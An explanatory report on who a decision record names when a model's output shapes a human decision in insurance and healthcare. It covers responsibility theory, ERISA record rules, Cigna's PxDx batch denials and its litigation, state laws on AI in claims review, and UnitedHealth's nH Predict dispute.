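# Who the Record Says Decided: Attribution of Joint Human-AI Decisions in Banking, Insurance and Healthcare

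## What a decision record says, and what it can leave out

Banks, insurers and hospitals keep a decision record for each decision they make about a person. It contains the outcome, the date, the reasons and the name of whoever was responsible. The person or system named in it as having decided is the decision-maker of record. Often a statistical or machine-learning model has produced an output, such as a score, flag, prediction or draft, before a person decides. Readers of the record often can't tell how much, if at all, that output influenced the decision.

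In an invented case, J. Smith, a claims reviewer at a health insurer, opens a request for three weeks of home nursing. A model has already recommended refusal. Smith accepts the recommendation, and the file reads "refused by J. Smith".

Nothing in that line is false, but a reader could take it as the answer to three different questions: what caused the refusal, who had the authority to refuse, and who is accountable for the refusal if it was wrong.

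The insurer gave Smith the power to refuse claims, and Smith, backed by the insurer, has to explain the refusal if the patient complains. The record is therefore right to name Smith as the person who had the authority and who must answer for the decision. But the patient can learn almost nothing from the name about what caused the refusal, because the file would be identical in three different cases. Smith may have read the claim, decided against it and only then looked at the model's recommendation. Smith may have leaned towards paying, then changed course because the model had picked up something real. Or Smith may have clicked "accept" without reading the claim.

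### Cause, authority and answerability

The distinction is old in law. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes it from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who separated causing an event, holding a role with duties attached, being legally liable and being morally responsible. According to the paper, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have legal duties or be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person. It also cannot be morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. An institution can be responsible in all four ways.

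One suggested test for causation is whether something is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. If Smith clicked without reading, the recommendation, the click and the insurer's rule that an accepted recommendation closes the claim were together enough to produce a refusal. Without the recommendation they would not have been enough, so the model output was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the click. If Smith had already decided to refuse, Smith's own judgement and authority were enough, and the recommendation did not contribute to the refusal. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what Smith decided, or would have decided, before seeing the model output. The file does not contain this information, and an insurer that wants to measure the difference has to plan for that in advance.

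Knowing who must answer for a harm is not enough to infer what caused it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as a precondition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, points out that a person can be vicariously responsible without having helped cause the harm, as an employer can be for an employee.

Ordinary people seem to make some of the same distinctions. In an experiment on AI-assisted bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) found that participants attributed authority, power and obligation to humans more than to AI systems. They assigned causal responsibility and blame to both to a similar degree, even though an AI system has no means of answering the people who blame it.

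If Smith had paid the claim, that would have been an override, meaning a final human decision that departs from the model output. An override is fairly good evidence that the person did more than follow the model. Agreement is much harder to interpret because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even against other evidence. Experiments on radiologists have measured this bias, and the way an institution arranges the work can encourage it. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, studied a municipality that was preparing to add an AI interviewing and scoring tool to its recruitment. In one possible design, recruiters and the hiring manager would stop scoring candidates themselves and instead meet to discuss the tool's ranking. Accepting the ranking would take no effort, while overriding it would require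 somebody to go through the detailed scores for each candidate.

In a more automated design there would be no such meeting. The tool would pass only the top-ranked candidates on to the next stage, and no human assessor would see the rest. The hiring manager would still make the final choice and be formally responsible for it. Brännström and colleagues asked whether that manager could take responsibility given how the decision came about, and they judged the question unanswerable for the candidates the ranking had cut. A record naming the manager would still be correct about who had the authority to decide.

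### Where evidence of the model's part may lie

Brandes (2026) argues in *Record Sufficiency* that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied in between, to which material and with what limits. He calls a record sufficient if it is true and if someone using only the record and the documents it refers to could explain the decision, see how far it applies, work through it again and challenge it. Smith's line is true but does not meet the other requirements.

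Evidence of the missing step may still exist somewhere else.

| Kind of record | What it might hold on Smith's refusal | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | The outcome, date and reasons, and Smith's name | The insurer, which writes and compiles it |
| Audit log | When the recommendation appeared, whether Smith opened the claim, when Smith clicked | Whoever runs the software: the insurer's technical staff or an outside supplier |
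| Model documentation | The model's purpose, data and test results, and nothing about this claim | The model's developer, often another company |

The audit log is the most useful of these for determining what caused a decision. An entry showing that Smith never opened the claim would answer much of that question, which even the most thorough model documentation cannot do. Brännström and colleagues compare the documentation to a manual in a drawer and the log to a wall of live gauges. A reader needs the manual to understand the gauges but cannot get readings from it.

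Their recruitment case had this problem with the parties reversed. Software scored most candidates' answers, and human evaluators scored a minority. The system documentation described how the tool chose between the two, but the scores sent to the recruiter didn't show which had produced them. An appeals assessor who saw a run of oddly low scores could tell that something was wrong but could not find out whether a person or a program had given them. After the assessment, the supplier had to disclose which candidates humans had scored.

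Adding a model can make some parts of a decision easier to check and others harder. The municipality's hiring had relied on informal meetings with few notes, so an appeals assessor could not tell from the logs whether staff had followed the procedure. With the tool doing the initial scoring, the assessor partly could. But the old logs had partly shown whether the facts raised in the appeal would have changed the decision, and the new logs did not show this at all. These are judgements about the structure of possible designs rather than measurements of a running system, and one of the researchers co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment.

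The decision record matters most, even though the log is better evidence, because it is usually what outsiders get. A customer starts from a refusal letter, and a court often considers only the file. Employee benefits in the United States are the clearest example. When a claimant sues under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal statute on employers' benefit plans, courts generally confine themselves to the administrative record. *Mayor v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Company* (2026) describes this as including "the materials compiled by the administrator in the course of making his decision". The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *Estate of Green v. Hartford Life & Accident Ins. Co* (2025) applies the same general rule. When an insurer administers the plan, it therefore compiles the evidence about its own challenged decision.

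Evidence beyond the file is difficult to obtain. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2025) cited an earlier refusal to allow discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) "merely to confirm that the record is complete". Another court stopped a claimant from investigating a medical reviewer's history across claims, according to The LHD/ERISA Advisor's *Court Blocks Plaintiff's Attempt to Conduct Discovery Into Claim Review History* (2021). That restriction matters particularly for automation bias, because a pattern that may be obvious across five hundred files will rarely be visible in one.

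Claimants can sometimes obtain material that the record leaves out. The Mayor ruling allowed the claimant to seek information that should have been in the record. The federal claims regulation also goes further than the courts' usual practice by entitling a claimant to all "relevant" records on request. Its definition of "relevant", quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, covers anything submitted, considered or generated in the course of deciding the claim. One plan tried to withhold the recording of a telephone call because, it said, it kept recordings only for quality assurance, apart from the claim notes. Thomson Reuters' *DOL Rejects Plan's Reasons for Refusing to Provide Recording and Transcript* reports the Department of Labor's response that an item is covered if it arose in the course of the decision, whether or not anyone relied on it. The U.S.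 Department of Labor's *Department of Labor Guidance on Disclosure of Audio Recordings* confirms that plans must disclose such recordings.

On that reasoning, a model's recommendation on Smith's claim would be relevant too. The letter concerns a phone call, though, and a patient has to suspect that a model exists before asking for its output. The regulation's provisions on notices and appeals, as published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), give patients little reason to suspect one. A health plan must give specific reasons for a refusal. It must disclose, or offer to disclose, any internal "rule, guideline, protocol, or other similar criterion" it relied on. Its appeal procedure must provide for identifying the medical experts whose advice it obtained, even if it ignored that advice. These provisions do not mention models, and it is unclear whether a model would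 count as a "similar criterion".

Legislators can require the missing fact. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms that remove a user's content to state whether they used automated means. But a platform can disclose automation without explaining its decision. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the content broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

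### Omitting the model and blaming the computer

An institution can err by naming the person and omitting the model, as Smith's insurer did. The patient then argues with Smith's reasons and never learns that there was a model's recommendation to contest. An institution can also make the opposite mistake of blaming the computer, which leaves nobody accountable for the decision.

The older worry is that people will blame the computer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in societies that hand important work to computers, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies all four to machine learning. When the computer is a scapegoat, people stop looking for human causes once they have found a mechanical one. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet played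 a causal part but had no intent. A second barrier is "many hands", where so many people contribute to a system that no one of them is plainly at fault. In Smith's case, these people are the model's developers, the suppliers of its data, the managers who bought it and Smith. A third is "bugs", the habit of treating software errors as a natural hazard. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because makers who advertise a model as 94% accurate can call its mistakes expected. The fourth is ownership without liability, where the software industry sells a product but disclaims responsibility for what it does.

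Nissenbaum's barriers explain how responsibility gets lost. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, finds that when responsibility does land on somebody, it tends to be the nearest human operator. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control back to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and its "final authority", although on a modern airliner the software does most of the flying. Smith's position is similar.

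However, a missing record and misplaced blame can each occur without the other. Investigators recovered the Air France flight recorders in 2011, and the official report described the frozen sensors, the design of the cockpit feedback and the crew's training along with the crew's mistakes. American news outlets still put the blame in the wrong place, with headlines about the pilots. In Smith's case, there may be no blame at all, because the patient accepts the refusal and nobody investigates. If someone later asked whether Smith or the model was at fault, they could not tell from the file. Evidence does sometimes lead to the right party being blamed. Elish gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed patients in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer rather than the technicians.

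Even a complete trail cannot show whether the person ever made a judgement their own, only where it came from. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses "unowned judgment" to mean an evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye's main example is academic peer review. A reviewer who takes a criticism from a model owns it if they have checked it and can defend it, but not if they cannot explain it, although their name is on the review. Likewise, if Smith cannot say why home nursing was unnecessary, the refusal is unowned even though the record clearly names Smith. Ye also warns that detailed traces can become a form of surveillance and give people reason to avoid the systems that keep them, which is a real drawback of asking for better records.

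### The case for naming only the person

There is a serious argument that Smith's file is fine as it stands. A 1979 IBM presentation slide, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Nobody can fine a model, strike it off a professional register or cross-examine it about its motives. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable for this reason. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a named person for every major decision at AI laboratories, to stop decisions from disappearing into "diffused responsibility". Adding the model's name to Smith's would give Smith an excuse, whereas a reviewer who knows that theirs is the only name on the refusal has a reason to read the claim.

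This argument is right about who should answer for a decision, and it counts strongly against listing a model as joint decision-maker. It is less convincing as a reason to leave the model out of the record. The American claims regulation already requires health plans to identify the medical experts they consulted, and nobody supposes that this makes the expert the decision-maker or relieves the plan of responsibility. A record could treat a model's output the same way, as information the named person had. The argument also assumes that the named person can explain the decision, and that whoever questions them knows enough to ask about the model. The cases from insurance, banking and healthcare will test both assumptions.

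## Cigna's claim denials signed by doctors in batches

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has refused claims on a very large scale in much the way Smith did. In March 2023 two news organisations, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that software picked out claims to refuse and that Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. The reporters relied on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff, several of whom would not be named. Cigna disputes their account, and no court has yet decided who is right.

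### How PxDx worked

The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Refusing a claim on medical grounds used to be expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that it could cost a few hundred dollars, because a nurse typically screened the claim and a medical director, a doctor whom the insurer employs to review claims, then considered it. For a cheap test, it cost less to pay the bill. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, led the team that made refusals cheaper. As he and other former staff described it, the process had five steps:

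1. Cigna drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each.
2. When a bill arrived after treatment, software compared the procedure with the diagnosis. If the two matched, Cigna could pay automatically.
3. If they did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signed a batch of these refusals electronically, without opening the patients' files.
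5. The patient received a letter refusing payment, which could bear that doctor's name.

One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Two others complained that the claims sent to them lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused about 60,000 claims in a single month. In two months, one colleague refused more than 80,000 and another more than 63,000.

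The counts for individual doctors came from a spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors every month as a scorecard. It listed their names and the number of cases each had handled, in a column headed "PxDx". Former Cigna doctors said these were counts of denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them. The best evidence of how the doctors worked was a productivity report that no patient would see. The average time per claim cannot show how long Dopke spent on any particular claim, but it limits how much the doctors could have read. If they had given a full minute to one claim in every hundred, they would have had about 0.6 seconds for each of the others.

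A 2014 company presentation gives some idea of what the software changed. Cigna was then paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and would save about $2.4 million, and they added it. This is an estimate of the process's counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happens with it and what would happen without it. Such estimates are usually hard to make, but here the alternative was known because Cigna had been paying all the claims. The figure was a forecast, though, and does not show how many of the 17,800 claims a doctor would have denied after reading the file.

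### One patient's letter

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test in the autumn of 2021 because his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain. The test confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, sent him a letter, signed by Dopke, saying it would not pay the $350 bill because the test was not "medically necessary".

The letter recorded the outcome, a ground for it and a decision-maker of record. It may also have held more detail. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in the lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna maintains that its PxDx letters give specific reasons, identify the coverage policy applied and explain how to appeal. But neither ProPublica's description of van Terheyden's letter nor Cigna's description of its letters in general includes whether the doctor had opened the patient's file,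 how many other denials the doctor signed at the same time or how long the review took. Van Terheyden suspected from the vague wording that Dopke had not taken much care, but he could not confirm this from the letter.

He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no documented vitamin D deficiency. He could dispute that reason, since a patient can hardly document a deficiency without a test. An independent reviewer then found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. His file contained a reason specific to him only because he appealed. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so the rest would get no explanation beyond the first letter.

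Ronald Hirsch, a physician at a firm that advises hospitals on billing, defended Cigna on this claim in ICD10monitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*. He noted that the report did not give the diagnosis code submitted with the test, so nobody could tell whether Cigna had followed its own policy. The objection is fair, because payment depended on that code. A laboratory's notice to its customers, CPL's *Cigna Coverage Policy Change*, shows that from March 2018 Cigna would pay for vitamin D tests only with a listed diagnosis code. The listed diagnoses included known osteoporosis and known conditions affecting the body's use of the vitamin. A test ordered on a hunch may well not have qualified. Cigna still publishes criteria of this kind, most recently in its *Medical Coverage Policy* (2026) on vitamin D testing.

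Hirsch also questioned whether a signature implies that the signer read anything, since he never assumed that the chief executive had personally checked his paycheck. He argued that if the medical director had helped to write the coverage policy, the refusal could certainly be attributed to that doctor. This is a reasonable account of where the medical judgement took place, because somebody decided once which diagnoses justify a test and software applied that decision to each claim. But it would support naming the policy and its authors in the letter, and Dopke only if she was one of them. The paycheck comparison also fails if the insurer has promised that a doctor will decide each case, which is what the lawsuit is about.

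### Cigna's account

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna Healthcare (2023), the group's health benefits business, described PxDx as a simple way to pay doctors faster for about 50 common, inexpensive services, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. The company said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it, and that a provider in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a refused claim.

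Cigna Healthcare adds in a longer fact sheet that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to PxDx and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1% of all its claims. A provider whose claim is refused can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code, or appeal. Cigna says that under Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older people, a mismatched code leads to an administrative refusal that the treating doctor has no chance to discuss with another doctor, whereas Cigna's medical directors review the mismatches and are available to talk. The company also denies that it profits from refusals or gives its doctors any incentive to make them, saying that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs.

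The 94% figure is compatible with the reporters' numbers. If 300,000 refusals were the remaining 6%, about five million claims would have gone through PxDx in those two months. Cigna's statement about the purpose of PxDx is harder to reconcile with the 2014 presentation, in which officials proposed adding a test to the list. Cigna was already paying for that test without review, so adding it could not have made approvals more automatic. Muney instead defended the process by saying it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to refuse.

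Cigna's fullest account of the doctors' role is in the scheduling report. Cigna said there that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", and could approve the refusal if they agreed that the service was unnecessary. It called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate but did not offer another. Its description does not include opening the patient's medical records, so the two sides may disagree more about whether looking at this information amounted to a decision than about what information the doctors had.

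Cigna also insists that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. It is certainly not machine learning, but a fixed procedure for comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the usual computing sense, though a very simple one. Because the procedure is so simple, anyone who has the codes on a claim and the list in force that day can work out exactly what the software would have produced, but they can't tell from these whether the doctor contributed anything.

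### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

The report led to official inquiries and a lawsuit. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to Cigna in May 2023, suggesting that the high rate of successful appeals meant policyholders were paying for care the insurer should have covered. California's insurance department was coordinating an investigation with other states. In July 2023, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and others sued Cigna in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed class of patients.

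Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) had six named plaintiffs and made three claims. It sought benefits that the plaintiffs said Cigna owed them under ERISA. It alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA to run the plans according to their terms and in the members' interest. It also alleged that Cigna had violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business practices that other laws forbid.

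Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in an order filed on 31 March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). The central issue was a term in the plans under which determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had complied because, on the plaintiffs' own account, doctors used PxDx. Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of its own plan, and Drozd assumed for the sake of argument that he should. He still rejected Cigna's reading, which he described as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicted with the plan's plain language.

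Drozd treated the state claim similarly. A California statute allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed health professional to refuse care for reasons of medical necessity. Cigna again replied that its doctors approved or denied the claims. Drozd answered that, on the facts alleged, the algorithm made the refusals, and a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it. He also held that ERISA did not displace the statute because the state law regulates insurance, since Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets a non-clinician decide what is medically necessary.

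Drozd took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, as a judge must when deciding whether a complaint states a valid claim. He concluded that a doctor's signature would not satisfy these plan terms if Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on a claim and failed to exercise judgement, but he did not find that they had done either.

Drozd dismissed much of the case. The claim for unpaid benefits failed because no plaintiff had identified a plan term that entitled them to the service they were refused. Kisting-Leung had relied on Cigna's published coverage policy for ultrasounds, but Drozd held that this policy was not the plan itself. So the plaintiffs may be able to show that the wrong decision-maker refused their claims without showing that Cigna owed them the money.

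He also dismissed the other two claims for Kisting-Leung and two more plaintiffs, this time on evidence. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, declared that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Cigna had no such letters for these three plaintiffs, so she concluded that their claims had never gone through PxDx. The plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut this. Kessel may well have been right, but who could challenge the process depended on the insurer's records, which the patients had no independent way to check.

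The remaining plaintiffs also had trouble identifying which of their claims involved PxDx. Randall Rentsch alleged that Cigna had used it to refuse several spinal injections. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx on one of his claims in 2016, but that claim was for drug tests. Cigna also denied sending the letters about three of the injections. Abdulhussein Abbas believed that PxDx had led to the refusal of a CT scan. Cigna denied this but admitted using PxDx on two of his other claims.

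Some letters did mention the process. According to the complaint, a 2016 letter to Rentsch indicated that PxDx had reviewed his claim, although he said he learned what that involved only from ProPublica's 2023 article. Drozd dismissed his claim under California law as too late, holding that he could not excuse his delay in suing because the letter had mentioned PxDx. His fiduciary claim survived because its time limit depended on what he actually knew. A letter that names a process may therefore start the time limit for suing even if the patient cannot tell from it what there is to sue about.

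According to the complaint, Samantha Dababneh's September 2023 letter also indicated PxDx review, but it was signed "Cigna Healthcare" and gave no doctor's name. The plaintiffs infer that no doctor was involved. It could equally mean that a doctor approved the denial and Cigna left the name off.

Abbas left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Dababneh and Rentsch as the only named plaintiffs and Dababneh as the only one with a claim under California law. By 24 August, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Its witnesses were testifying once for both this case and *Snyder*, a similar class action in Connecticut. These documents and depositions could show what Dopke and her colleagues did in a way that the letters could not. The parties proposed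 a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification, with the last replies due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027.

### Why the signature was there

Under PxDx, Cigna needed a doctor only to refuse a claim. Software could pay a claim whose codes matched, but many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons, and Cigna's own plans promised the same. The doctor's signature allowed Cigna to turn a mismatch between two codes into a medical refusal. An insurer in this position has a strong reason to get the signature but much less reason to pay for the review that is supposed to come first, because the record looks the same whether or not the doctor read the claim.

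Cigna compared its system with Medicare's, but ProPublica reports that Medicare's system blocks wrongly coded claims without rejecting them on medical grounds. Cigna could have taken a similar approach and told van Terheyden that the code on his bill was not on its list. He would then have known what had happened and what his doctor might correct. It is a separate question whether his plan would have allowed a refusal on that basis.

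### Laws that require a clinician to decide

The statute that Drozd applied predates the current wave of AI legislation, but California added to it with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. The new provisions cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that a health plan uses to review medical necessity, including after treatment. Cigna itself describes PxDx as software, so disputing the word "algorithm" would make it harder to escape the law than before. The tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and it would be difficult to consider all of these in 1.2 seconds per claim.

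Other states passed related laws in 2025, some of which took effect in 2026. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial on medical grounds individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" and lets the state insurance commissioner inspect how reviewers use such systems. Nebraska prohibits using an AI-based algorithm as the sole basis for a denial on medical grounds and requires reviewers to disclose that they use one. Maryland has restrictions like California's and requires insurers to report to the state whether they used AI or other software in making denials.

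These laws make it harder to defend signing a denial without reviewing the claim, but none of the five appears to require a claim's file to show what the software recommended or how long the clinician spent. California gives regulators access to the tool and requires written policies on its use and oversight, which amounts to model documentation. Maryland comes closer, but a report that software played a part does not show whether the doctor would have decided differently without it. Arizona sets the most demanding standard for the doctor, but the words "reviewed by a medical director" could appear in a file whether or not the judgement was independent. European data protection law has a similar difficulty with its test of meaningful human involvement.

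State insurance laws also do not cover many patients. Employers that pay their workers' claims from their own funds are largely exempt from them under ERISA, and private Medicare plans follow federal rules. Those federal rules matter in the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool.

### What insurance supervisors ask for

American states supervise insurance individually and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its model bulletin on AI, adopted in December 2023 and since issued by about half the states, calls for insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems. Supervisors may ask to see that programme, an inventory of models, information about data and testing, and contracts with suppliers. Under the bulletin, insurers should match their controls to the risk to consumers, and one factor they may weigh is how far humans are involved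 in the final decision. An insurer that counts signatures like those Cigna collected as human involvement could therefore conclude that its software needs less control.

In 2026 about a dozen states were testing an NAIC evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires for examiners. The questionnaires cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, and the details and data of its high-risk systems. Because the questions are about systems, examiners could learn that an insurer has something like PxDx and who is in charge of it, but not what a medical director did with one patient's claim.

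California's older regulations on fair claims handling may come closer. They require the insurers they cover to keep claim files detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct the relevant events and their dates. They do not specify whether relevant events include a software flag or the time between a doctor's opening a claim and signing the refusal. Supervisors could specify that both count, and insurers might not have to collect anything new, since Cigna's internal documents already contained an average review time.

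## UnitedHealth's predicted length of stay

UnitedHealth, the largest seller of private Medicare plans in the United States, describes a more careful process than Cigna's. It says that a doctor considers each refusal individually and that its software cannot refuse coverage. Much earlier in the process, the software predicts how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and their families allege in a federal lawsuit that this prediction in practice determined when their coverage stopped. UnitedHealth denies this, and the case is still some way from trial.

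The patients were members of Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides Medicare benefits under a contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. After a bad fall, for example, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation. In July 2019, UnitedHealth began using naviHealth, the company that owns the prediction tool nH Predict, to manage this care. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020.

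### What nH Predict produces

UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing that opposes the patients' requests for documents. For each patient, the tool estimates the length of stay, the intensity of therapy, the function the patient may regain, the risk of returning to hospital and the help needed at home. It also shows where similar patients went after discharge. Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the comparison draws on about six million past patients.

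A prediction of 17 days is based on how long similar patients stayed. It may be a good guide for arranging a wheelchair or a home nurse, but it can't show whether this patient will be able to climb the stairs on day 17. Past stays also depended partly on what insurers would pay for, so a prediction that appears to reflect only recovery may also reflect earlier coverage decisions.

### From the prediction to the notice

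The prediction goes first to a care coordinator, a licensed professional such as a nurse or physical therapist who deals with the facility and the family. Coordinators use it to plan the patient's discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether the care is still medically necessary. On the review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may not refuse care themselves. If the medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage.

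| Step | What somebody or something writes down | Under whose name |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict compares the patient with past patients | An "Outcome Report" containing the predicted length of stay | The tool's |
| The coordinator plans a review | The review date and the facility's clinical records | The coordinator's |
| The coordinator approves more days or refers the case | An approval or a referral | The coordinator's |
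| The medical director decides | A decision on coverage | The medical director's |
| The patient receives the notice | The last day of coverage and how to appeal | The plan's or the facility's |

The table's names for the coordinator's two steps are inferred from who does the work. The notice is a standard federal form that attributes the decision to the plan or the provider and has no field for a doctor's name. A patient who appeals gets a more detailed explanation.

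UnitedHealth Group maintains that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict". It employs about 122 medical directors, each trained for eight to twelve weeks, and about 1,500 coordinators who handle continuing stays. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, has also said the tool does not make coverage determinations, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

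Even if all of this is true, the prediction could still affect the outcome. Suppose the prediction is 17 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. The medical director, who has never seen the prediction, independently finds that the patient no longer needs daily skilled care and ends the coverage. Without the prediction, the coordinator might have scheduled the review for day 21, and the insurer would have paid for five more days of care. A decision record naming the director would be accurate, but it would give the patient no reason to ask why the review happened on day 16.

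UnitedHealth adds that coordinators are responsible for the schedule and set it using their own clinical judgement. How freely they could use that judgement depends on what the company expected of them.

### How a staff target can turn a prediction into a decision

Potter, drawing on reporting by the health news outlet STAT, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's own doctor advised. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) similarly alleges that naviHealth evaluates coordinators directly on their adherence to the tool's outputs and disciplines or dismisses those who deviate. UnitedHealth denies the allegation about discipline and dismissal.

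On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A coordinator who had to meet that target for every patient would have had almost no discretion. If the target applied to an average over many patients, the coordinator could have let one patient stay longer and shortened another's stay to compensate, but then the second patient's coverage would have depended partly on the first patient's recovery. It is unclear from Potter's account which kind of target it was.

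Either way, a target of this kind can make a prediction binding without anybody giving the software authority to decide. A coordinator who wants to meet it can schedule reviews earlier, refer a case instead of approving three more days, or press the facility to prepare for discharge. A conscientious coordinator might also take any of these steps for clinical reasons, and the patient's file would look the same. Evidence of the pressure would be in a performance review or a training presentation, which nobody would consider part of the patient's record.

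### The rise in denials

The other main piece of evidence is an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. According to figures the plaintiffs cite from it, UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. They link the increase to the adoption of naviHealth and nH Predict.

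The tool is only one possible explanation for such a large increase. When naviHealth took over, UnitedHealth changed both the reviewers and their software, and a national rate cannot separate their effects. The 2019 figure is also a poor baseline, because naviHealth was already at work for half of that year. The rate is for post-acute care, which includes inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth Group says naviHealth does not use nH Predict.

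The Senate staff were also counting refusals of prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before care begins, whereas most of the plaintiffs complain that UnitedHealth cut off care that had already started. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation and that coordinators have not used it for those reviews since May 2023. Coordinators may therefore have used it for some reviews during the years the Senate staff examined.

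### The "90% error rate"

News reports and social media posts often repeat that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure is an allegation from the lawsuit. As Potter explains, it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it does not measure the tool's errors. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

If an insurer ended coverage for 100,000 patients, at the alleged rates 200 would appeal and 180 would win, while nobody would review the other 99,800 decisions. Based on the appeals alone, the insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unreviewed decisions were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

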